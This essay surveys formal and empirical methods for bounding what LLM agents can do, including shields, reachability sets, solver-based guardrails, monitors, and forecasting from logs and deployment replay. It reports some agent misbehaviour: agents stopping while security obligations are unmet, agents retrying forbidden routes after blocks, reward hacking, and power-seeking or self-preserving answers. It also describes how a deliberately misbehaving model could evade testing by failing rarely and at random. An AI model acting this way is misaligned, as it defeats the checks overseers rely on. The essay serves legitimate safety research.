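An agent can also do harm by leaving something undone. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an obligation as a safety-critical action that an agent should take but has not taken. In one real run, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. It stopped when the new feature's tests passed, without making the server reject expired sessions, so an old session cookie still worked after it should have expired.

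Feng and colleagues looked for such omissions in a benchmark that tests whether agents' code works and is secure. They considered only runs where the code worked, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the cause of each security failure. Some failures had both causes.

| Agent's model | Runs that failed the security tests | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
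| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

On these figures, a monitor that caught every forbidden action would have missed the security failures in about half of GLM-5.3's runs. The labels depend partly on how the failure is described, since "it did not add the expiry check" and "it finished with an insecure login" can refer to the same event.

That ambiguity is useful to the developer. "The agent eventually adds the check" is a liveness property, but "the agent never finishes while the check is missing" is a safety property in which the forbidden action is stopping. Feng and colleagues tested an intervention for when agents try to stop, using 186 coding tasks. When an agent first tried to finish, a separate guard model listed the obligations that the guard had found, and the agent could then continue working. The share of tasks on which the code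 passed both the functional and the security tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Asking the agent just to recheck its work raised the share to 8.1%.

Noticing what an agent has left undone is difficult. On 120 runs with unfulfilled obligations, which two engineers had reviewed, the best of 14 existing models found 49% of the obligations. No existing model produced a complete and correct list in more than 10% of the runs. The guard model that Feng and colleagues trained for this task found 57.5% of the obligations and produced a correct list in 21.7% of the runs. Five of the existing models found an average of 43% of obligations when at most four actions separated the earliest obligation from the end of the run, but only 25% when more than 16 did.

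An open-ended agent may never try to finish, so a check at the end might never run. *ContrAgent*, a system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), monitors an agent's tool calls against rules such as "every request must eventually receive a response". A rule's status can remain "active" while an obligation is pending, which means only that nothing has failed permanently yet. A deadline would show whether the agent has met the obligation in time, but the developer would then have to count waiting as an action, because the agent can miss a deadline by doing nothing.

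Obligations also mean that an agent can't always stay safe by stopping. Christiano counted doing nothing of interest as acceptable, and an agent that stops can't take a forbidden action. But in one training scenario for Feng and colleagues' guard model, an agent has decrypted a backup of customers' invoices into a temporary file that later jobs on the same machine could read. If the agent stops there, the records stay exposed.

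### Conditions nobody can check in time

According to Alpern and Schneider, a violation of a safety property can be recognised at a specific point. Their definition assumes that someone can see the system's complete state, which neither the assistant nor its overseer can. When the assistant pays an account because of a forged approval, it breaks the firm's rule at once, but people may not find out until the manager reads the bank statement two weeks later.

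The theorem remains true if the developer applies it to situations instead of histories, but a useful assistant can no longer meet its condition. Since a forged approval can have the same text as a genuine one, the assistant could give the forbidden payment zero probability only if it also refused the permitted one. The developer can replace the rule with one the assistant can check, such as paying only accounts that the manager has confirmed on the bank's own website. The guarantee then covers the new rule, and the developer has to make a separate assumption about the world, that nobody else can use the manager's login.

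Undetected violations also distort δ. If reviewers recognise only half the violations in the assistant's records, the true rate is twice what they report. They may not know what share they miss, and a forgery good enough to deceive the assistant has a fair chance of deceiving them too.

The guarantee no longer applies after the first violation. The developer checked only histories that had been safe so far, so she has shown nothing about what the assistant does once it has paid a thief. This hardly matters if the first violation is already a catastrophe. But an agent may commit a smaller violation unnoticed and keep operating for months, so she needs a separate argument about what it does after a violation of that kind.

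### Copies that fail together

The bound *T*δ extends to many copies of an agent. If *k* copies each take *T* steps, and δ bounds the chance of a first violation at each step of each copy, the chance that any of them breaks the rule is at most *kT*δ. This holds even if the copies tend to fail together, because adding the probabilities does not require independence. But the bound does not show how many copies will fail at once, which matters because the firm may be able to absorb one bad payment but not a thousand on the same morning.

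Shared weights are a bigger problem for arguments that rely on one copy catching another's mistakes. Suppose two copies must both approve each payment, and each approves one in 1,000 forged invoices. If their errors were independent, both would approve one forgery in a million. But copies that share weights and read the same text may make the same errors, so both could approve as many as one in 1,000.

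The same problem arises in assume-guarantee reasoning. Abadi and Lamport call two specifications orthogonal if no single step can break both. If an assumption and a guarantee are orthogonal, the developer only has to prove that the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does. This is easier than proving that the guarantee holds one step longer, and it implies the same result. But two copies that react to the same message at the same time may both fail in a single step. The developer then has to show that each copy keeps its guarantee even at the step where the other fails.

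Copies can also break a rule together when neither would have broken it alone. Suppose the account holds 10,000 euros and two copies each read the balance before either pays 6,000. Either payment alone would fit within the balance, but together they exceed it. Abadi and Lamport describe a similar fault in a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One process stores the other's number and may subtract the stored value after the number has changed. The process works correctly only if the other number stays fixed at certain times. The firm could similarly let only one copy make payments at a time, or give each copy its own limit of 5,000.

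*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate obligations of this kind for several learning agents. Each agent may rely on the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. This arrangement can certify safety only if the obligations together imply the shared objective. For example, a limit of 5,000 euros per copy protects an account that holds 10,000 if there are two copies. If the firm adds a third copy with the same limit, the limits no longer protect the account, even though every copy keeps to its own.

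### An incomplete environment model

The developer has to take the safe-so-far histories from her model of the environment. If the model leaves out a possible reply, she never checks what the agent does after it, and the model checker has the same limitation. The agent may therefore pass the check and still break the rule the first time it receives that reply.

She can reduce this risk by including more possibilities in the model than she expects to occur. But if she allows 1,000 replies per turn instead of two in the ten-invoice example, the number of safe-so-far histories rises to about 10^33. A larger model also doesn't protect against events it omits, including the output of tools the assistant hasn't written yet.

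*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes verifiable commitments for AI agents, treats this as a general limit of proof. A proof can relate a system to a model of the world, but it can't show that the model is accurate. For example, a record may show that a payment stayed within budget even though the service charged additional fees that weren't counted. The paper therefore examines which assumptions the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them, and what happens if they fail.

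The developer can make her assumption explicit by guaranteeing the assistant's behaviour only for as long as the world follows her model, plus one step. If a supplier then sends a kind of message that her model does not include, the guarantee covers everything up to the message's arrival, but not the assistant's reply. The assistant may not notice anything unusual, since a language model receives the message as more text in its context.

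## Bounds that hold whatever the agent does

The first-violation argument reduces the number of histories a developer has to check, but she still has to find out what the agent does after each one. She can avoid that by working out what any policy could bring about in a given environment, then having separate software block the actions that could lead to harm. The result holds even for an agent with a hidden trigger, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

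### A five-state example

Suppose the office assistant handles one invoice at a time, and the bank sends waiting payments at moments the firm doesn't control. The following table lists every state, action and possible result.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An invoice has arrived, and its account is unconfirmed | Ask the manager | 1 or 2 |
| | Pay | 3 |
| 2. The manager has confirmed the account | Wait | 2 |
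| | Pay | 5 |
| 3. A payment to an unconfirmed account is waiting at the bank | Cancel | 1 or 4 |
| | Wait | 3 or 4 |
| 4. The bank has sent money to an unconfirmed account | None | 4 |
| 5. The bank has paid a confirmed account | Take the next invoice | 1 |

The forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its starting point. From state 1, one action can lead to states 1, 2 or 3, and two actions can lead to any of the five states, including state 4, which breaks the firm's rule.

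An assistant that always waits for confirmation before it pays reaches only states 1, 2 and 5. A developer who doesn't know how her assistant behaves can use all five states as an over-approximation. That set may include states the assistant never reaches, but it includes every state the assistant can reach, as long as the table is right.

The backward reachable set contains every state that can lead to a given state. All five states can lead to state 4, since even a correct payment returns the assistant to state 1, where it could pay the next invoice too early. It is more useful to find the states in which the assistant can no longer be sure of avoiding state 4:

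1. Start with a set that contains only state 4.
2. Add any state in which every action might lead into the set. State 3 qualifies, because the bank may send the money before a cancellation arrives.
3. Repeat until no other state qualifies. State 1 doesn't, because asking the manager leads only to state 1 or 2.

The remaining states, 1, 2 and 5, form the safe set. If the assistant can take only actions that are certain to keep it there, then being in the safe set is an invariant. This requires blocking only one action, paying in state 1.

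These five states can replace an enormous number of histories. The developer doesn't have to show that the agent treats those histories alike, because the table covers every action the agent might take in each state.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call a program that does this blocking a shield. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe one. They designed shields for agents that are still learning, but the second kind also works on an agent with a fixed policy.

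They compute the safe set by treating the task as a game between the agent and its environment. On each turn the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent responds. The safe set consists of the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever observations the environment chooses.

One example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of hot water. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and between zero and one litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve can therefore add six litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game has 602 states. Building the shield doesn't require knowing how much energy the heater uses, which the agent is trying to learn.

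A shield has to act early enough that a safe action always remains. A simpler filter that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, because the tank would then hold at most 99. A second later, the filter might have no acceptable action left, since closing the valve would break the three-second rule and leaving it open could make the tank overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, with their shields, an agent that starts in the safe set and takes only safe actions will always have another safe action available. This is because in every state of the set, at least one action keeps the agent in the set whatever the environment does next. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a tank with a closed valve may slowly run dry.

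The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the valve lets in three litres per second, the agent wins the game whatever happens to the tank, so the violation can occur in the real tank without contradicting the proof.

A shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so the shield forbids more. In the five-state example, the developer might worry that the manager could withdraw her confirmation just before the bank pays. If the developer lists state 3 as another possible result of paying in state 2, the shield will block that payment too. The assistant will then never pay anyone, though it will still have a safe action in every state it reaches.

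*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the work of writing the model by generating it automatically from small grid-world games. It then computes the shield once, before training. On a slippery floor beside lava, where even a careful agent may fall in, it uses the lowest probability of ever touching lava that any policy could achieve, and users can set different thresholds. In a game with a pursuer, it assumes the pursuer moves in the worst possible way for the agent. The model is easy to obtain because each game is already a program, but a firm has no such program for its suppliers.

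### A guardrail for language-model agents

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language-model agents in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. They define the states an agent can reach under its policy and the states that violate a written list of rules. They then try to prevent the two sets from overlapping by using an outside barrier that doesn't rely on the agent's training.

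The agent must submit each action as a structured request, such as a transfer with a stated amount. A program translates the request into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the resulting state would obey the rules. If it wouldn't, the system blocks the action.

In one test, the state consisted of the total paid out that day, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level. The limit was 500, and only an agent with a privilege level of at least 10 could change it. The total could never exceed the limit. If the agent had already transferred 200 and 250, the solver would reject a request for another 100 because it would bring the total to 550.

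The proof is by induction. The first state obeys the rules, every approved action leads to a state that obeys them, and a rejected action leaves the state as it was. No reachable state can therefore break the rules, whichever model chooses the actions. This relies on several assumptions:

- Every action passes through the barrier.
- The structured request describes everything relevant that the action will do, with no side effects.
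- The agent cannot change the rules or the recorded state.

The induction also assumes that the state stays the same when the barrier rejects an action. This is reasonable for a spending limit, because the day's total rises only when the agent makes a transfer. But it fails for the water tank, whose level changes by itself, and for a bank account from which the tax office is about to collect money. In those cases the barrier would have to look ahead, as a shield does.

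Wu and colleagues tested the barrier with several language models. On the transfer task, the barrier made the right decision in every case for all five models that produced valid runs. When a second language model judged the actions instead, accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average and the judge about 15 seconds, but the first figure covers only the solver, while the second includes writing a full answer.

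The perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed, because the test cases turned on the same rules that the solver enforces. Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark. They also acknowledge that the barrier proves only that no written rule has been broken, not that the agent is safe. The proof doesn't cover hazards that the rules leave out.

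### Backward reachability inside a model

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, look for the backward reachable set inside the language model. Their method, BRT-Align, treats the model as a system that moves to a new internal state with each token it writes. The failure set contains the states in which a separate classifier rates the text as offensive. The backward reachable tube (BRT) contains every state that will lead to such text before the model finishes.

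Each internal state *z* is a list of numbers taken from one layer of the network at the latest token. ℓ(*z*) is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, so it is zero or negative when the text counts as a failure. The value of a state is the lowest ℓ that the model will reach from there:

*V*(*z*ₜ) = min of ℓ(*z*ₛ) over all steps *s* from *t* to the end

If *V* is zero or negative, the text has become offensive or is going to. There are far too many internal states to list in a table, so Karnik and Bansal train a small network to estimate *V*. One version learns how risk develops from token to token, and the other learns only from the final result. They compared both with two earlier methods on completions by Llama 2 7B:

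| Monitor | Unsafe completions flagged | Safe completions left alone |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, trained token by token | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, trained on final results | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

The token-by-token version typically warned seven to ten tokens in advance. Karnik and Bansal also used the estimates to adjust the internal state when a warning appeared. With this version, 54% to 85% of the completions that would have been offensive became inoffensive, depending on the model, but the responses were somewhat less relevant to the prompts.

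False alarms would be common in ordinary use. About 14% of Llama 2's completions on one of the prompt sets were unsafe, or 141 in every 1,000. If the error rates in the table held for that mixture, the token-by-token version would flag 139 of those 141, along with about 215 safe completions, so roughly three in five warnings would be false.

A true backward reachable set would support a guarantee, but an estimate of it supports only a prediction with a measured error rate. The estimate can be wrong, and the state at the latest token leaves out much of the stored context that affects what the model writes next. Karnik and Bansal also assume that the model always picks the most probable token, and they test only for offensive language.

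An agent raises a further difficulty because its next internal state often depends on input from outside. For example, the office assistant's internal state can't determine whether a supplier will reply with a forged account number.

### How agents respond to blocked actions

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for language-model agents. It reports that runtime guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences, and that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Methods that check a whole workflow in advance can handle larger workflows, but somebody has to write the workflow down first, and most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.

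Keeping an agent within the rules does not ensure that it finishes its work. In one study in the review, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they kept trying other unacceptable routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because the study used only two open models and nobody has replicated its figures.

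Another system in the review replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. With it, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of offering an alternative, but they suggest that a shield should leave the agent a useful action as well as a safe one.

Dantas and colleagues suggest an explanation that no study in their review tests. Refusals may be rare in an agent's training, so each one may put the agent in an unfamiliar history where it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes could compound as in the *T*² bound for imitation learning. If this is right, a shield excludes some dangerous states but makes histories full of refusals more common. A developer who tested her agent without the shield would know little about its behavior in those histories.

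### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of guarantee for powerful AI in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. The evidence can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation.

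They doubt that testing alone can support long-term guarantees, because using a system changes the inputs it receives. For example, a self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it, but engineers can limit the traffic on a bridge without predicting what the bridge will do.

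A serious objection to the proposal is that nobody may be able to write a good enough world model for open-ended tasks. The office assistant's world includes suppliers, thieves and the output of every program it might write. Wu and colleagues accept that the number of possible action combinations grows quickly as agents gain access to more systems, and that a finite model may miss some.

Language models can help write formal models, but they are unreliable. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one. About 96% of its translations followed the rules of the formal language, but only about 25% meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model preserved the meaning in 34% of its translations. A verifier can give a valid proof about a mistranslated problem, and that proof will look as convincing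 as a proof about the intended one.

One reply is that the world model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover only the effects that matter to the safety specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. They also allow developers to use several models at once if they are unsure which is right. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly note that a shield's model can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many or is only partly known. For example, the water-tank model needs limits on the flow of water, but it doesn't have to explain why the flow varies.

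This reply works well for narrow rules but mostly fails to answer the objection for broad ones. If the rule is that the assistant must never pay an unconfirmed account, the developer has to model the ways the assistant can move money. She can allow suppliers to write anything, because no message can move money without a payment request. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a broad rule, that a system must never take an action that could plausibly harm a person. Almost any email might contribute to harm somehow, so a cautious model would have to block nearly all of them, and a more permissive one would have to predict how people respond.

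### Why undecidability does not rule out bounds

The post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* reports a proof that verifying an arbitrary agent's safety over an unlimited run is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the correct answer for every agent. The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for all programs.

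For any program *P*, we can build an agent that runs one step of *P* on each turn and pays a thief if *P* finishes. The agent is safe exactly when *P* runs forever, so a verifier that was right about every agent would solve the halting problem.

Groups of agents can cause a similar difficulty. Dantas and colleagues note that if each agent sees only part of the state and remembers everything it has seen, no algorithm can determine in every case what the group can jointly bring about.

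These results rule out a verifier that gives a correct yes or no for every agent. They allow a verifier that certifies only safe agents but fails to certify some safe ones. For example, a developer could certify only agents that have no means of paying anyone. She would reject many harmless agents, but she would never certify the agent that runs *P* if it had a bank login.

Blocking actions removes the need to determine whether *P* finishes. If a shield stops every payment to an unconfirmed account, the agent that runs *P* will obey the rule either way. The developer has to analyse the model of the payment system, which can be small and finite however complicated the agent is.

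Wu and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because a model's behaviour is undecidable, an adversary will always be able to make an unprotected agent reach a forbidden state. Undecidability means only that no general method can identify all the safe agents. Some agents may still be safe, and a developer may be able to prove that a particular one is.

More encouragingly, the same post reports that a randomized method can verify safety over any fixed number of steps in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The post therefore recommends checking short periods repeatedly.

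Short checks don't automatically add up to a long guarantee. Suppose an assistant queues a payment to an unconfirmed account just before the period covered by one check ends. It hasn't yet broken the rule against paying such accounts, but by the start of the next period it may be too late to cancel the payment. For a long guarantee, each check would also have to show that the period ends inside the safe set, which the developer would first have to compute.

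### What each restriction costs

A developer can also make an agent easier to bound by letting it do less. Suppose the assistant has ten turns, and on each turn it can search the drive, write to a supplier, ask the manager or submit a payment. Each action has two possible replies, so there are eight possible action-reply pairs per turn and 8^10 possible histories. The table shows what happens as the developer adds restrictions one at a time.

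| Restriction added | Possible histories | Work the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,073,741,824 | None |
| Horizon: it stops after five turns | 32,768 | Anything that takes longer than five turns |
| Tools: it cannot write to suppliers | 7,776 | Finding details that only a supplier has |
| Memory: it forgets everything after each turn | 6 per turn | Using an account number that it found on an earlier turn |
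| Permissions: it cannot submit payments | 4 per turn | Paying invoices |

By the last row, the developer can easily test every history, but the assistant has become little more than a search box.

The number of histories is a poor measure of safety, though. If the developer removes only the permission to pay, the assistant still has 60,466,176 possible histories over ten turns, too many for her to examine one by one. But it can't send money in any of them, and it can still do all its other work. If the firm cares only about payments, the other restrictions prevent a lot of useful work and add little protection. If it also worries about confidential files, the restriction on writing to suppliers may be worth the work it prevents.

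A shield would be less restrictive, because it could let the assistant pay confirmed accounts and block payments to any others. The firm would then have to trust the shield and the model behind it instead of the assistant. It would have to make sure that the model includes every way the assistant can move money, and update the model whenever it adds a tool. It would also have to make sure that every payment request passes through the shield, that the assistant can't alter the shield, and that the shield's records match the bank's.

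These are claims about ordinary software and company procedures, which engineers can often inspect more easily than a neural network's weights. But a proof about the five-state table can't establish them. For example, state 2 requires the manager's confirmation, but a shield that accepts a forged confirmation will let the payment through.

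## Estimating reachable situations from logs and trial deployments

A shield needs a model of every way the agent can do harm, and a developer may not have one for open-ended work. The developer can instead let the agent run, record which situations arise, test the agent on them, and expand its use in stages. Whether this is enough depends on how well safe behavior so far predicts safe behavior in later use.

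### What a million safe steps show

Hubinger's formula, *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1), gives the chance of at least one failure in *m* steps of use after *n* test steps without one. After a million safe test steps, the chance is about 0.1% for the next thousand steps and about 50% for the next million. For any long test without a failure, the chance is about 50% over a period of use as long as the test.

The result hardly changes for a model that misbehaves on purpose but can't tell tests from use. Suppose it gains only if it passes all *n* tests and then misbehaves at least once in *m* steps of use. Its best plan is to misbehave rarely and at random. Hubinger calculates that if such a model passes, it misbehaves at least once in use with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). With a million tests and a thousand steps of use, it would pass every test about 37% of the time.

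Both calculations assume that every step has the same chance of failure, independently of the others. An agent that shapes its own inputs breaks this assumption, and how much the developer can learn from a million safe steps then depends on how she arranged them. Suppose she wants to know the risk in one run of 1,000 steps.

If her tests were 1,000 separate runs of 1,000 steps each, she can count runs instead of steps. With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 1, the risk is still about 0.1%. If they were 100,000 runs of ten steps each, she has never seen the agent take an eleventh step. For the remaining 990 steps, *n* is zero and the formula gives a risk of 99.9%. The tests contain no direct evidence about those steps, so this figure comes entirely from the starting assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, and it isn't a useful forecast.

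Even whole runs are not independent if they share a notes file, because one misleading note can affect every later run. The developer then has to count the whole deployment as a single run. After one clean deployment, the chance that the next one fails would be one in three.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information per query than a plain test, which records only whether the model failed. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 100 times out of 100 and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying.

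Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value tends to rise as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way, in which the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. If that factor is one half, the values might be:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
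|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measurement |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The method fits this pattern to the ten highest values in the test set and extends it to larger numbers. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the pattern, but with only ten values, a different sample of queries can noticeably change the forecast.

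In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 such requests. Of their forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk in about a third of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the values. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They caution that these answers may not match what a model does on more open-ended prompts.

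A developer could apply the same idea to an agent by taking 1,000 histories from a trial and having the model choose its next action many times after each one, without carrying out any of these actions. This would reveal that the office assistant had a 1 in 500 chance of paying a thief at a point in the trial where it asked the manager instead.

All 1,000 histories would still come from the trial. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, by up to three orders of magnitude, and kept the distribution the same. They note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses. With an agent, the distribution also changes because longer runs produce histories unlike those in short runs. The method forecasts only what a larger number of similar histories would contain.

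### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests unreleased models on records of real use. *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes an early version of this method. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the model's original reply, and had GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, then unreleased, write a new one. Automated monitors then searched the new replies for deception and other misbehaviour.

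In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how common a given fault will be after a new model is released. They sample conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model reply. Their forecast is the share of these replies that have the fault. The models judged that they were being tested far less often than in traditional evaluations, and about as rarely as in real use.

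The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The results were mixed:

- Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.
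- Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds, though it did better for those that changed most.
- The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

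To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removed any error from using the old model's conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so these came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the old model's conversations would have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5.

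This is encouraging for chat models, but the study's design made a small effect likely. It replaced only one reply in each conversation, and people had written much of what came before. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. The main analysis excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and conversations with attached files. In an agent's history, almost everything after the first instruction is the agent's action or a response to one. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools of agents used inside OpenAI, but such a simulation is itself an environment model, and its errors affect the forecast.

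### Histories the old model never reached

Logs show which situations the previous model reached, and the next model may go elsewhere. In some cases a developer can correct for this. The environment's factors in the probability of a history are the same for both models, so they cancel when she divides one probability by the other:

P_new(*h*) / P_old(*h*) = π_new(*h*) / π_old(*h*)

So she can work out how much more often the new model would produce each recorded history, and weight that history accordingly, without knowing anything about the suppliers or the bank.

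The weights soon become unusable. Suppose the old assistant wrote to the supplier about 10% of invoices without bank details, and the new one writes about 90%. A history with one such message counts nine times as much. A history with ten of these invoices, in which the assistant writes about all ten, counts about 3.5 billion times as much. The new assistant would do this in 35% of its runs, but the old one would do so in about one in ten billion, so a million recorded runs would almost certainly contain no example. If the old assistant never wrote to suppliers, there would be no such histories to reweight.

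Replaying the old histories would show that the new assistant tends to write to suppliers, but not what it does with their answers. Finding that out requires letting it write and recording what happens, much as DAgger does in imitation learning. Trial deployments serve the same purpose and produce records of the model the firm plans to use.

### Learning a model from an agent's records

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, ProbGuard, that uses such records to issue warnings. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to fetch a parcel are each harmless alone, but together they can start a fire.

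Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts the agent's recorded moves from one state to another. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", an estimated probability of 17%.

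The result is a Markov chain from which a program can calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Threshold | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
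|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of the violation before it happened in all seven dangerous scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios. With a threshold of 70%, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

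With enough records, the method guarantees that the estimated chance of staying safe is within a chosen distance of the true chance, at a chosen level of confidence. For the household tasks, an estimate within ten percentage points at 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not cover the monitors they tested, as they acknowledge. An error of ten percentage points would also hide a one-in-a-million risk.

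Collecting more records would not remove every gap. The learned chain contains only states that appear in the records, so it gives no probability for a state the agent has never visited. To cover unrecorded moves between known states, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to each move that the experts consider possible. If a state has 184 recorded moves and three possible successors, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1 in 187. This probability depends on how long the developer has watched, not on whether the missing move is harmless or catastrophic. For driving, the guarantee with this correction would need an impractical number of records. The alternative needs only 185 to 1,016 records, but it assumes that moves nobody has seen can't happen.

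The yes-or-no conditions can hide a new situation too. If the office assistant's monitor records only whether the manager has confirmed an account, it will treat a forged confirmation as a familiar state and give a reassuring estimate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from badly chosen conditions. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current state, but an agent with a notes file may act on something it wrote weeks earlier.

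Using the monitor also changes what the agent sees. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collected their records before deployment and did not update them, so the agent received no warnings in the recorded runs. Once a warning enters its prompt, the agent has a kind of history that the records do not contain.

### How many deployments it takes to learn the world's response

A developer who retrains her agent after each trial also changes the inputs it will receive next. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, ask how many deployments she needs before this process can settle. They aim for a performatively stable mixture, which is a random choice among several models such that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

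Their method deploys a model, collects data and measures how the average loss on those data would change if the parameters moved slightly in each direction. It uses these measurements to discard part of the remaining range of parameters, then deploys a model from what is left. After enough rounds, it calculates offline how often to use each deployed model.

For a model with *d* parameters and a permitted error of ε, the number of deployments is roughly

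*d* · log(1/ε)

With ten parameters and ε = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/ε. Needing fewer deployments matters because a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The result allows people to respond to each model in any way, even strongly or abruptly, provided that their response depends only on the model in use.

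Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. A developer therefore can't count on a few trials to learn how an arbitrary world will respond. By the same formula, a language model with billions of parameters would need billions of deployments. The formula wouldn't strictly apply, though, because the method needs a convex loss, one whose graph has no separate valleys, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Farina and Perdomo also leave open the case in which the data depend on earlier deployments, as the contents of a notes file do.

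A stable mixture can be unsafe even though it has a low average loss on its own data. The method also chooses the next model to deploy by how informative the deployment will be, so it may choose an unsafe one.

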